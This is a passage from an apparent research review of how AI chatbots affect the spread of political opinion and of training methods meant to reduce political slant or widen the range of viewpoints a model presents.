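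Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. This is weaker evidence than the field experiment, because nobody would notice a one-point change in national opinion among everything else that moves it. Such a change could still matter because, as Naaman points out, 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. But they would all have to move the same way. If supporters and opponents of a policy each move toward the other side, the changes largely cancel out.

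### Whether people become more alike

Several experiments have found that people who write with AI produce more similar texts. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), people wrote argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike across writers and, as a group, less varied in words and content. GPT-3 had no such effect. This difference between the models fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers.

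Padmakumar and He traced most of the loss of variety to the text InstructGPT contributed, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. So the experiment provides no evidence that the writers had begun to think alike. Their readers would still see a narrower range of arguments, which could matter if much of what people read about politics is written with similar assistants.

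A smaller experiment had 118 people in India and the United States complete writing tasks related to their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. Here people's writing did converge, but in style and cultural detail rather than political opinion. The experiment's abstract is in the US National Science Foundation's public archive.

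Three other studies come closer to measuring whether political differences shrink:

- In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no evidence that AI could make them more confident.
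- Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI messages could moderate some people's attitudes. Effects on how people regarded their political opponents were weaker and inconsistent.
- *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used a chatbot that posed as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue. As its title states, going against people's expectations of a partisan reduced polarization.

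None of these is a direct test. A woman may become less sure that the top tax rate should fall sharply but still believe it should, so her confidence can drop without any change in the spread of opinion. Two parties can also come to dislike each other less while disagreeing just as much.

| Study | Could it detect a shift to one side? | Could it detect shrinking differences? |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by comparing the spread with and without an assistant, but its main results compare averages |
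| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in the same way |
| Potter and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from the scores before and after |
| Fisher and colleagues' partisan chatbots | Yes | Only within the users of each chatbot |
| Velez and colleagues | Not from the main result | Partly, since it shows whether opposing camps moved closer |
| Padmakumar and He | No | In essays, but not in opinions |
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | No | In confidence, but not in positions |

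Few studies seem to have directly measured how AI affects the variation in people's political opinions, but existing data could provide some measurements. Jakesch and colleagues published their data, so anyone could check whether opinions varied less among people who used the same assistant than among people who wrote alone. The survey's main question would be a crude measure because it sorted people into only three groups, but the ratings of individual sentences offer more detail.

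### The *Financial Times* analysis

The best-known claim that chatbots bring people's political views closer together comes from Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the *Financial Times* in March 2026. He used survey data on people's political beliefs to create simulated users and had them discuss politics and society with leading chatbots. He concluded that every chatbot nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok pulled conversations toward the centre-right, while ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them toward the centre-left. The chatbots also almost never endorsed conspiracy theories, such as a link between vaccines and autism.

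James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, attacked the method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, Burn-Murdoch did not measure how far anyone's opinion moved. He calculated it by averaging the simulated user's view with the chatbot's answer:

new view = 0.8 × user's view + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

If every user hears the same answer, this formula guarantees that the spread of opinion will fall by 20 percent. Two users who start 4 steps apart on the tax question must end up 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 steps apart, because the chatbot's part of the sum is the same for both. It makes no difference what the chatbot recommends:

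| User's starting position | After hearing position 3 | After hearing position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

In both columns, the standard deviation falls from about 1.1 to 0.88. A chatbot that told everyone to support the sharpest possible tax rise would reduce differences of opinion just as much as one that recommended no change. Whenever the chatbot's answer lies between the two extremes, people at both ends must move inward.

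Real chatbots give different users different answers, and sycophancy makes those answers lean toward the user's own view. Suppose each one-step difference between users changes the chatbot's answer by *s* steps. The spread of users' opinions then becomes 0.8 + 0.2*s* times its original size. If *s* is 0.5, the spread falls by 10 percent. If *s* is 1, the chatbot's answers differ as much as its users do, and the spread stays the same. The spread grows only if *s* is above 1, meaning the chatbot exaggerates the differences between its users.

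Rosen-Birch accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, but Burn-Murdoch reports that the result held when chatbots knew a user's leanings. This suggests that chatbots' answers vary less than their users' opinions do, but it does not show that people's opinions change.

The 20 percent weight is harder to defend. Burn-Murdoch justified it with the study of British political opinions, in which models were told to persuade. Rosen-Birch objects that the study doesn't support a uniform shift of 20 percent toward whatever a chatbot favours. He also doubts that simulated users, which tend to be agreeable, can represent real people. Under the same formula, a weight of 2 percent would reduce the spread by at most 2 percent, provided chatbots don't lean away from their users. Velez and colleagues found a small effect, which suggests that the weight in everyday use may be well below 20 percent, although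 their chatbot argued against each user instead of giving its default answer.

### Less extremism or fewer options

If chatbots do pull people toward the centre, one interpretation is that this reduces extremism. People who are less certain may listen more, and there is some evidence that AI is well suited to encouraging this. In experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more receptive to an opposing argument when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person. They were also more willing to share the argument and felt less hostile toward the other side.

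The other reading is that people end up with fewer positions they would seriously consider. The centre-left and centre-right views that Burn-Murdoch found in chatbots are only two of many, and the leading models often give the same arguments for them. If millions of people moved a little closer to those views, fewer would argue for a sharp tax cut or propose taxing land instead. A steady pull toward the centre would also make it harder for new movements, as environmentalism and feminism once were, to find early supporters.

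Which reading applies should probably depend on the subject. When someone stops believing that vaccines cause autism, they have corrected an error and nothing of value is lost. Opinions about tax rates depend partly on values, so moving closer to the average opinion is not an improvement in itself. The reason for the change also matters. One person might move from position 1 to 1.4 after reading the best case for all five positions, and another might make the same move because a chatbot mentioned only position 3. Both would have the same score in the *Financial Times* analysis, though the first would know far more about the debate.

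### What a decisive experiment would measure

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure both the variance of people's opinions and the number of positions they can name. They could ask people to list every position on the top tax rate that a sensible person might hold, with a reason for each, and have coders count the distinct answers. They should not show people a list of options, since recognizing a position is much easier than recalling it.

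The experiment would have to run for months with real users who were free to discuss whatever they liked. Researchers could randomly assign each user to a chatbot that gives a single moderate answer to political questions, one that sets out the range of positions, or one that declines to discuss politics. They would measure opinions and count positions at the start, at the end, and some months later. Comparing average opinions would also show any shift to one side.

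Detecting a small change in the spread of opinions takes many people. If opinions follow a bell curve and each group has *n* people, the standard error of the difference between two groups' standard deviations is about 1/√*n* of the standard deviation itself. To have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the usual significance level, a change has to be about 2.8 times this standard error. Detecting a 5 percent fall in the standard deviation would therefore take about 3,100 people per group, and a 2 percent fall about 19,600. Measuring everyone's opinion at the start would reduce these numbers. The *Financial Times* formula implies a 20 percent fall when everyone hears the same answer. Detecting that would take only about 200 people per group, so testing the claim on real people would be fairly cheap.

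Even this design would miss some effects, because people also read what others write with AI. A person who never uses a chatbot could still encounter fewer arguments if her newspaper's columnists all used the same one. To capture these effects, researchers could assign whole towns or universities to one chatbot and measure everyone's opinions, including those of people who don't use it.

Using both measures would be more informative than using either alone. If the variance in opinions fell while people could name more positions, the chatbot would have made them more moderate and better informed about the alternatives. If both fell, people would know of fewer alternatives. If people named fewer positions but the variance stayed the same, an opinion poll would not detect the loss.

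## Trials of remedies

Researchers who try to correct political bias in a language model mostly retrain it toward a target, such as a poll, the midpoint between two parties or a list of viewpoints. The target determines whether the remedy can address slant or a narrow range of viewpoints. They usually report how much closer the model came to its target, but few check how the retraining affected the other problem. A remedy for one may therefore have worsened the other without anyone noticing.

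### Training toward public opinion

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who discuss an issue before recommending a policy. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, trained a model toward the preferences of such an assembly, but theirs had no citizens in it. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, played every member. The procedure had five steps:

1. The researchers paired up 373 possible outcomes to make 15,932 questions, each asking which of two outcomes is preferable.
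2. For each question, they drew ten citizens from US census records, with an age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. They assigned each one a party according to the parties' shares in that state.
3. The ten held a discussion of two turns. At each turn, a randomly chosen member gave an opinion in one to three sentences.
4. All ten voted.
5. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each outcome as often as the assembly had.

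If *p* is the share of votes for outcome A, and P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of choosing each outcome, the training minimizes

loss = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

This is lowest when P(A) equals *p*. If seven of the ten citizens vote for A, the model learns to choose A about 70 percent of the time, as Source B would.

On 3,187 questions kept out of training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority 41.7 percent of the time before training, which is worse than a coin toss, and 79.6 percent afterwards. The test counts only majorities, so it doesn't show whether the model learned how the votes divided.

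The claim that training also reduced political bias rests on a chart. Mazeika and colleagues had several models choose between US policy proposals, and had Llama 3.3 70B do the same while playing politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. They plotted all the choices on two axes. They describe the trained model's bias as visibly reduced but give no number for the reduction. Llama 3.3 70B played both the citizens and the politicians, so if it misrepresents conservatives, the error affects both the training target and the chart used to check the result.

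The simulated assembly is also a weak stand-in for a real one. As the paper describes the procedure, at most two of the ten members speak before the vote. Ten votes are also too few to reflect public opinion reliably. If 60 percent of the public prefers A, a random group of ten will still produce a majority for B about 17 percent of the time. Simulated people also tend to be too alike, and giving them detailed demographics, as this assembly did, may not help. In Yao's study, human judges compared answers from personas with full demographics to answers from personas with only an occupation. They rated the answers from the detailed personas as broader in 29 percent of comparisons and narrower in 38 percent. That difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to expect a gain from the added detail.

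Nobody measured the effect on the range of viewpoints. In the test, the trained model only had to pick A or B, so there were no written answers to check for missing viewpoints.

### Election results as the default

Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers and an adviser to xAI, proposed election results as a simpler target. He told *WIRED* in February 2025 that they would be a good default for now, though models might eventually align with each user instead. He thought a model should lean slightly toward Trump, who had just won the popular vote.

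An election has advantages over a poll. Everyone's vote counts once, officials publish the result, and no researcher chooses the wording. But it is unclear how to turn a vote count into an answer about policy. Trump won 49.8 percent of the vote and Kamala Harris 48.3 percent. A chatbot that divided its space in those proportions would look almost the same as one that gave the two sides equal space. If it adopted the winner's positions by default, it would resemble Source A and ignore nearly everyone who voted for somebody else.

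Votes for a candidate are also a poor guide to voters' views on particular issues. In November 2024, Missouri voters chose Trump by about 18 points and, on the same day, added a right to abortion to the state constitution. A chatbot that inferred their views on abortion from the presidential result would have got them wrong. More than a third of eligible Americans didn't vote, and positions that no major candidate held would get no share.

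The most serious objection to this default is that chatbots would describe the party in power more favourably to voters using them to judge its record before the next election. A small lean might not matter much, but it would always help the party that won last time.

### Asking the public for rules

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked real people how a chatbot should behave, rather than what they thought about politics. They recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, though the sample excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on proposed rules on Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, and could add their own. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the researchers had 275 rules, with 38,252 votes cast on them.

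Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each rule *s* by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

consensus(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

A rule that 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other support scores only 0.38. If the first group contained nine tenths of the participants, that rule would have nearly 90 percent support overall and would easily pass a simple majority vote. The formula protects the smaller group, much as equal approval does. The cut-off was 0.723, so even a rule with 90 and 80 percent support (0.72) would fall just short of it.

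The researchers turned the winning rules into a list of principles, called a "constitution". They trained one model on this list and another on Anthropic's own, keeping the rest of the training identical. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list focused more on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. It included several rules about giving balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation.

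The model with the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including age and disability, and did as well as the other model on language and mathematics. But when Huang and colleagues tested both models on the opinion polls in OpinionQA, the model with the public's rules matched Americans' opinions less closely, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

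So a model that followed the public's rules moved away from the public's opinions. This makes it harder to argue that a representative chatbot should have typical opinions, because a fairly representative group of Americans wrote the rules and mostly asked for impartiality. But this is only one experiment, and a model that declines to answer doesn't present any viewpoints. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the public's model presented more of them.

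Mazeika and colleagues could probably have used real voters in their assembly, which cast about 159,000 votes. Huang and colleagues' participants cast about 38 votes each. At that rate, some 4,200 people could have cast as many votes as the assembly, though without the discussion.

### Learning one person's opinions

Another way to match public opinion is to train models on people's survey answers. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates, 21 American voters and six German parties. Each model learned an outlook from the survey answers, without a description of the person or party, and then predicted answers to questions left out of its training.

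The researchers first trained most of the models on invented arguments for and against each policy. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. The model wrote a short rationale before choosing an answer, and earned

reward = 0.25 × format + 0.01 × length + 1 × correct

Here "format" is up to four points for laying the answer out properly, "length" is a penalty for a rationale that is longer or shorter than intended, and "correct" is 1 if the choice matches the person's and 0 otherwise.

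The table gives macro-F1 scores for Magistral 24B, the largest model tested. Macro-F1 averages performance over the possible answers, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common one.

| | Random guessing | Shown the person's other answers, no training | After both stages of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss candidates (yes or no) | 50.0 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| German parties (yes, neutral or no) | 33.3 | 26.2 | 53.2 |
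| American voters (yes, neutral or no) | 33.3 | 19.2 | 45.4 |

Training clearly helped, but models that score 45 are still far from capturing how someone thinks. The trained models also had a slant in an unusual direction. On a map of all candidates in the 2023 Swiss election, they tended to be closer to the centre and more conservative than the candidates they imitated.

A collection of such models could in principle reproduce the distribution of opinion in a country. Berdoz and colleagues consider this too expensive for now, because a representative sample would need a model for every respondent. They didn't measure the range of viewpoints covered. Each model generates arguments for one position, and these may differ from the person's own reasons. The German parties had added comments explaining their answers, but for the Americans and the Swiss the researchers used invented arguments.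 In one example, a model trained on a right-wing American's answers generated a defence of unequal chances in life as an incentive to work hard.

### Treating opposing sides alike

Training a model to treat two sides evenly is easier than training it to match public opinion, because it requires no poll. A developer can give the model matching requests about each side and reward it for treating them alike. Vendors to the US government have a practical reason to do this, since the only example of a bias test in the federal guidance uses paired prompts.

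*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the fault it aims to fix. When asked to attack Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of the religion. When asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a shorter critique that blamed particular laws and extremist movements. Neither answer states a political position, so a test that measures only stated opinions would miss the difference.

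Researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts, half for each of two aims. For the first aim, balanced language, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. An AI judge placed the model's answer between the two on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward was highest at 3. For the second aim, helpfulness, a judge scored answers from 0 (a refusal or extreme hedging) to 5.

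A model rewarded only for balanced language can score well by saying little of substance, and if it is rewarded only for helpfulness, it can do so by writing propaganda for anyone who asks. On the balance prompts, the researchers therefore multiplied the reward for balance by a score for helpfulness, so that a perfectly balanced but useless answer received no reward.

The researchers tested the model on 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, using a different AI judge from the one used in training. They also ran Anthropic's paired test.

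| Model | Consistent language | Helpfulness | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model beat much larger ones on all three measures. The result on Anthropic's test is the most convincing, because the researchers wrote neither the requests nor the scoring method, whereas their own test uses the same list of 38 manipulative techniques as the training. Their name for the helpfulness measure, "helpfulness consistency", is slightly misleading, because the measure averages the helpfulness of all the answers. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50 percent, the same as a model that half-helped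 both. This hardly matters at a score of 95.1 percent, since the two sides could differ by at most about 10 points.

Phan and colleagues did not measure how closely answers matched public opinion or how many viewpoints they included. They acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus, and suggest that developers may prefer a citizens' assembly as the target, citing the simulated one. In the tax example, the midpoint between arguing for a sharp cut and arguing for a sharp rise could be an essay that supports leaving the rate alone, or an essay that presents only the two extremes. Both essays could earn an equally high reward, although neither mentions a small change.

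A developer may also have to work with training data that is already slanted. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to reduce the harm by labelling the slant. They generated 3,240 pairs of political requests and had a model answer each request in one of four editorial styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these answers, with a label in each request describing the style. After training, they gave the model a label it had never seen, "unbiased".

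On Anthropic's test, a model trained on answers labeled with their political slant was even-handed 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained on the same answers without labels. Random labels gave no improvement (49.4 percent), so the benefit came from describing the slant correctly. Refusals also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5 percent.

However, the original model, with no extra training and the same instruction to be unbiased, scored 82.0 percent. It refused more often, at 8.7 percent, but a developer who could leave out the slanted data would probably get better results by doing so. The method is more promising where nobody can remove the slant, for example because all the available raters share it. Harris and colleagues did not measure the range of viewpoints or the match with polls.

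### Widening the range

An instruction to consider diverse perspectives does little by itself, so some researchers have built variety into the system. Shangbin Feng and colleagues made an early attempt, which *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes. They trained six small models on news and social media from the left, centre and right, and connected them to a large model. The system has three modes, one for each kind of pluralism:

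- **Overton:** all six small models comment on the question, and the large model summarizes their comments in one answer.
- **Steerable:** the large model picks the comment that best fits the perspective the user asked for, and bases its answer on that.
- **Distributional:** the large model answers once with each comment in view, and the system averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

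In the first mode, answers covered more of the values that a reference list linked to each situation. The gain over the best alternative was 28 percent for one large model and 50 percent for another. Human judges also thought these answers reflected diverse values better. In the distributional mode, the system's answers were closer to survey results from various countries. The system therefore improved on both standards, but in different modes. Nobody checked whether the summaries matched public opinion, or how much of the range of viewpoints a reader would see in the distributional mode.

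A developer can easily add a missing community by training one more small model. But running seven models for each answer is slow, and the system's range of viewpoints depends on which six communities its developers chose.

Fu and colleagues trained a single model to list several perspectives without being asked, then summarize them. The reward has three parts: up to 1.5 points for the share of a reference list of perspectives that the answer covers, up to 0.3 for keeping the perspectives distinct, and up to 0.2 for the layout. Each perspective in the answer can match at most one on the list, to prevent one vague sentence from counting several times.

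When the researchers gave the first two parts, coverage and distinctness, equal weight, a measure of coverage on questions with five listed perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7, while distinctness rose by only about one point.

The researchers applied the method to models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. They measured the change in coverage on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions, using an AI judge in place of human raters. The untrained models were given an instruction to present multiple perspectives, which the trained models did not need.

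| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Political questions, before | Political questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.295 | 0.342 | 0.258 | 0.273 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.258 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.394 | 0.424 | 0.343 | 0.387 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.337 | 0.428 | 0.265 | 0.363 |

Qwen3 8B made the largest gain on political questions, equivalent to covering roughly one more viewpoint on a typical question with nine or ten. GPT-5.4, given the instruction, still did best overall at 0.441, but the small Llama model scored slightly higher on politics, with 0.387 against 0.376. On the researchers' own test set, the trained Qwen3 8B beat GPT-5.4 by a wider margin (47.2 to 39.2), but the trained models had an advantage because that test comes from the same source as their training data.

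A language model wrote the perspectives on the reference list, and people then reviewed them. Viewpoints that the model left out earn no reward, and these are probably the ones that most need adding. The reward also does not discourage distinct positions that nobody holds. Fu and colleagues did not train the models to state how many people support each perspective, and did not test whether the answers matched public opinion.

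### Restoring variety after post-training

Post-training concentrates a model's answers on a few options. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to replace it with a training method that avoids this. They start from a base model and show it a description of a task followed by many answers in random order, such as one person's survey responses or a set of poems in the same form. The model has to predict each answer in turn. It can't know which will come first, so it does best by giving every possible answer the probability it has in the data.

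They gathered data from more than 40 sources, trained three models on some of the sources and tested them on others. One test used GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of surveys from many countries. The scores are Jensen-Shannon divergences, the square of the distance that Durmus and colleagues used, so lower is better.

| Model | Base version | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
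| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Spectrum tuning does much better than ordinary post-training and about as well as the base models. Most of its benefit therefore comes from avoiding harm that post-training would have done, although Sorensen and colleagues also found small improvements over the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons across all their datasets.

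The researchers also measured variety on 22 tasks with many correct answers that a program could check. Given only a description of the task, the spectrum-tuned Gemma produced about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with about 6 for the better of its two ordinary versions. The base models gave varied but mostly invalid answers, while the post-trained ones gave valid answers but kept repeating them.

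Spectrum tuning is therefore one of the few remedies tested for both variety and match with public opinion, and it improved both. But the variety is spread over many answers and was not political. A spectrum-tuned model is a practical version of Source B, so someone who asks it once about income tax may still get only one position. It is also a worse assistant, scoring below ordinary post-trained models on general tests and often ignoring instructions such as a five-word limit.

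### Leaving the choice to users or the market

If each user could choose a chatbot's perspective, or companies offered chatbots with different outlooks, nobody would have to choose one standard of neutrality for everyone.

Neither option works very well yet. When *Modular Pluralism* steered ChatGPT toward the supporters of a party, it matched their most common answer on 54 percent of survey questions, up from 46 percent without the system. Newer models may do better, but a user who asks for her party's view could still often get something else. Commercial chatbots also vary less than their advertising suggests. In the *Washington Post*'s audit, Gab's supposedly conservative Arya gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

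If these methods did work, a society could hear more viewpoints overall while each person heard fewer. Suppose people hold three positions on a question, and every chatbot gives the same answer, which covers two of them. Every reader sees those two positions, and the third is missing. If three companies then each launch a chatbot that argues for a different position, and people pick the one they agree with, all three positions circulate, but each reader sees only the position she already held.

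An auditor who pooled the answers would find a wider range of viewpoints. For example, Poole-Dayan and colleagues' eight models together covered many more viewpoints than any one of them did, but only someone who reads all eight answers gets that benefit. Gentzkow and Shapiro's study of newspapers suggests that people would choose among models according to their politics. The wider supply still has some value, because a new argument can reach people through friends, journalists and opponents. The trials of steering didn't follow any users, so they don't show how much reaches people this way.

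A developer can reduce the harm by having a chatbot give a broad answer first and take a side only on request. Users could still get a speech for a sharp tax cut if they wanted one, and those who never thought about perspectives would see several. OpenAI's current rules are close to this, since they let users request a viewpoint but forbid the model to guess one.

### One question under five methods

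Suppose a city is deciding whether to charge drivers for entering its centre. Seventy percent of residents want no charge, 20 percent want a charge at rush hour, and 10 percent want one all day. A resident asks a chatbot what the city should do and gets an answer of about twelve sentences. The last column of the table shows the mismatch between the space each position gets, over all readers, and its share of public opinion, measured as in the tax example.

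| Method | What one reader gets | Positions she sees | Mismatch in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering to the reader's view | Twelve sentences for the position she already holds | 1 | 0% |
| Opinion sampling | Twelve sentences for one position, picked at random in proportion to its support | 1 | 0% |
| Two-sided balance | Six sentences for no charge and six for a rush-hour charge | 2 | 30% |
| Full coverage | Four sentences for each position | 3 | 37% |
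| Full coverage with support stated | The same, plus a sentence giving the 70, 20 and 10 percent | 3 | 37% |

Steering and opinion sampling both get a perfect score for matching, but steering shows no reader an opposing view, while sampling shows one to 46 percent of readers (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9), most of them in the minority camps. Under sampling, readers with the most common view are the least likely to see it challenged. An opponent of any charge has a 30 percent chance of reading the case for something else, compared with 90 percent for a supporter of the all-day charge.

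The views included in a two-sided answer depend on how the developer picks the sides. The table uses the two largest camps, which leaves out the all-day charge. Picking the two extremes instead would leave out the rush-hour charge, which might be the obvious compromise.

Full coverage includes every position, but it gives a third of the space to one that a tenth of residents hold, so a reader could easily conclude that the city is evenly divided. Stating the level of support for each position corrects that impression without cutting the least popular one to a single sentence, as proportional space would. This is the most promising way to combine the two standards, because the answer explains the full range of positions and gives the reader accurate information about public opinion.

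One drawback of covering the range of viewpoints is length. Thirteen sentences are enough for three positions, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues found an average of 9.6 groups on political questions, which would take about 38 sentences at four per group. A developer could merge similar groups or offer the details on request, but would then have to decide which differences readers can do without.

False balance is harder to remove. Koehler's experiment suggests that correct numbers don't always prevent it. Readers may remember three equally long arguments but forget the percentages. Other readers may see the percentages and side with the majority just because it is the majority.

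On factual questions, such as whether a charge reduces traffic, the answer should report how strong the evidence is, not how many people support the charge. It should use the poll only for questions of value, such as whether it is fair to make drivers pay. Most political questions mix the two, so a good answer has to separate them.

Finally, the method needs a good poll. A survey of 1,000 residents would put support for the all-day charge at roughly 8 to 12 percent, while a survey of 100 would put it anywhere from about 4 to 16 percent. The result could also change if the question mentioned that the money would pay for buses, or if the pollsters included commuters from outside the city, who would pay the charge but can't vote there. For many local questions there is no poll, and a model that estimated the figures itself could be badly wrong, because models have done poorly at predicting survey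 results.

A developer could train for this by adding a second part to Fu and colleagues' reward, one that compares the levels of support in an answer with the latest poll. This would work only for questions that pollsters have asked. For other questions, the chatbot could still set out the three positions and tell the resident that nobody has measured how many people hold each one.
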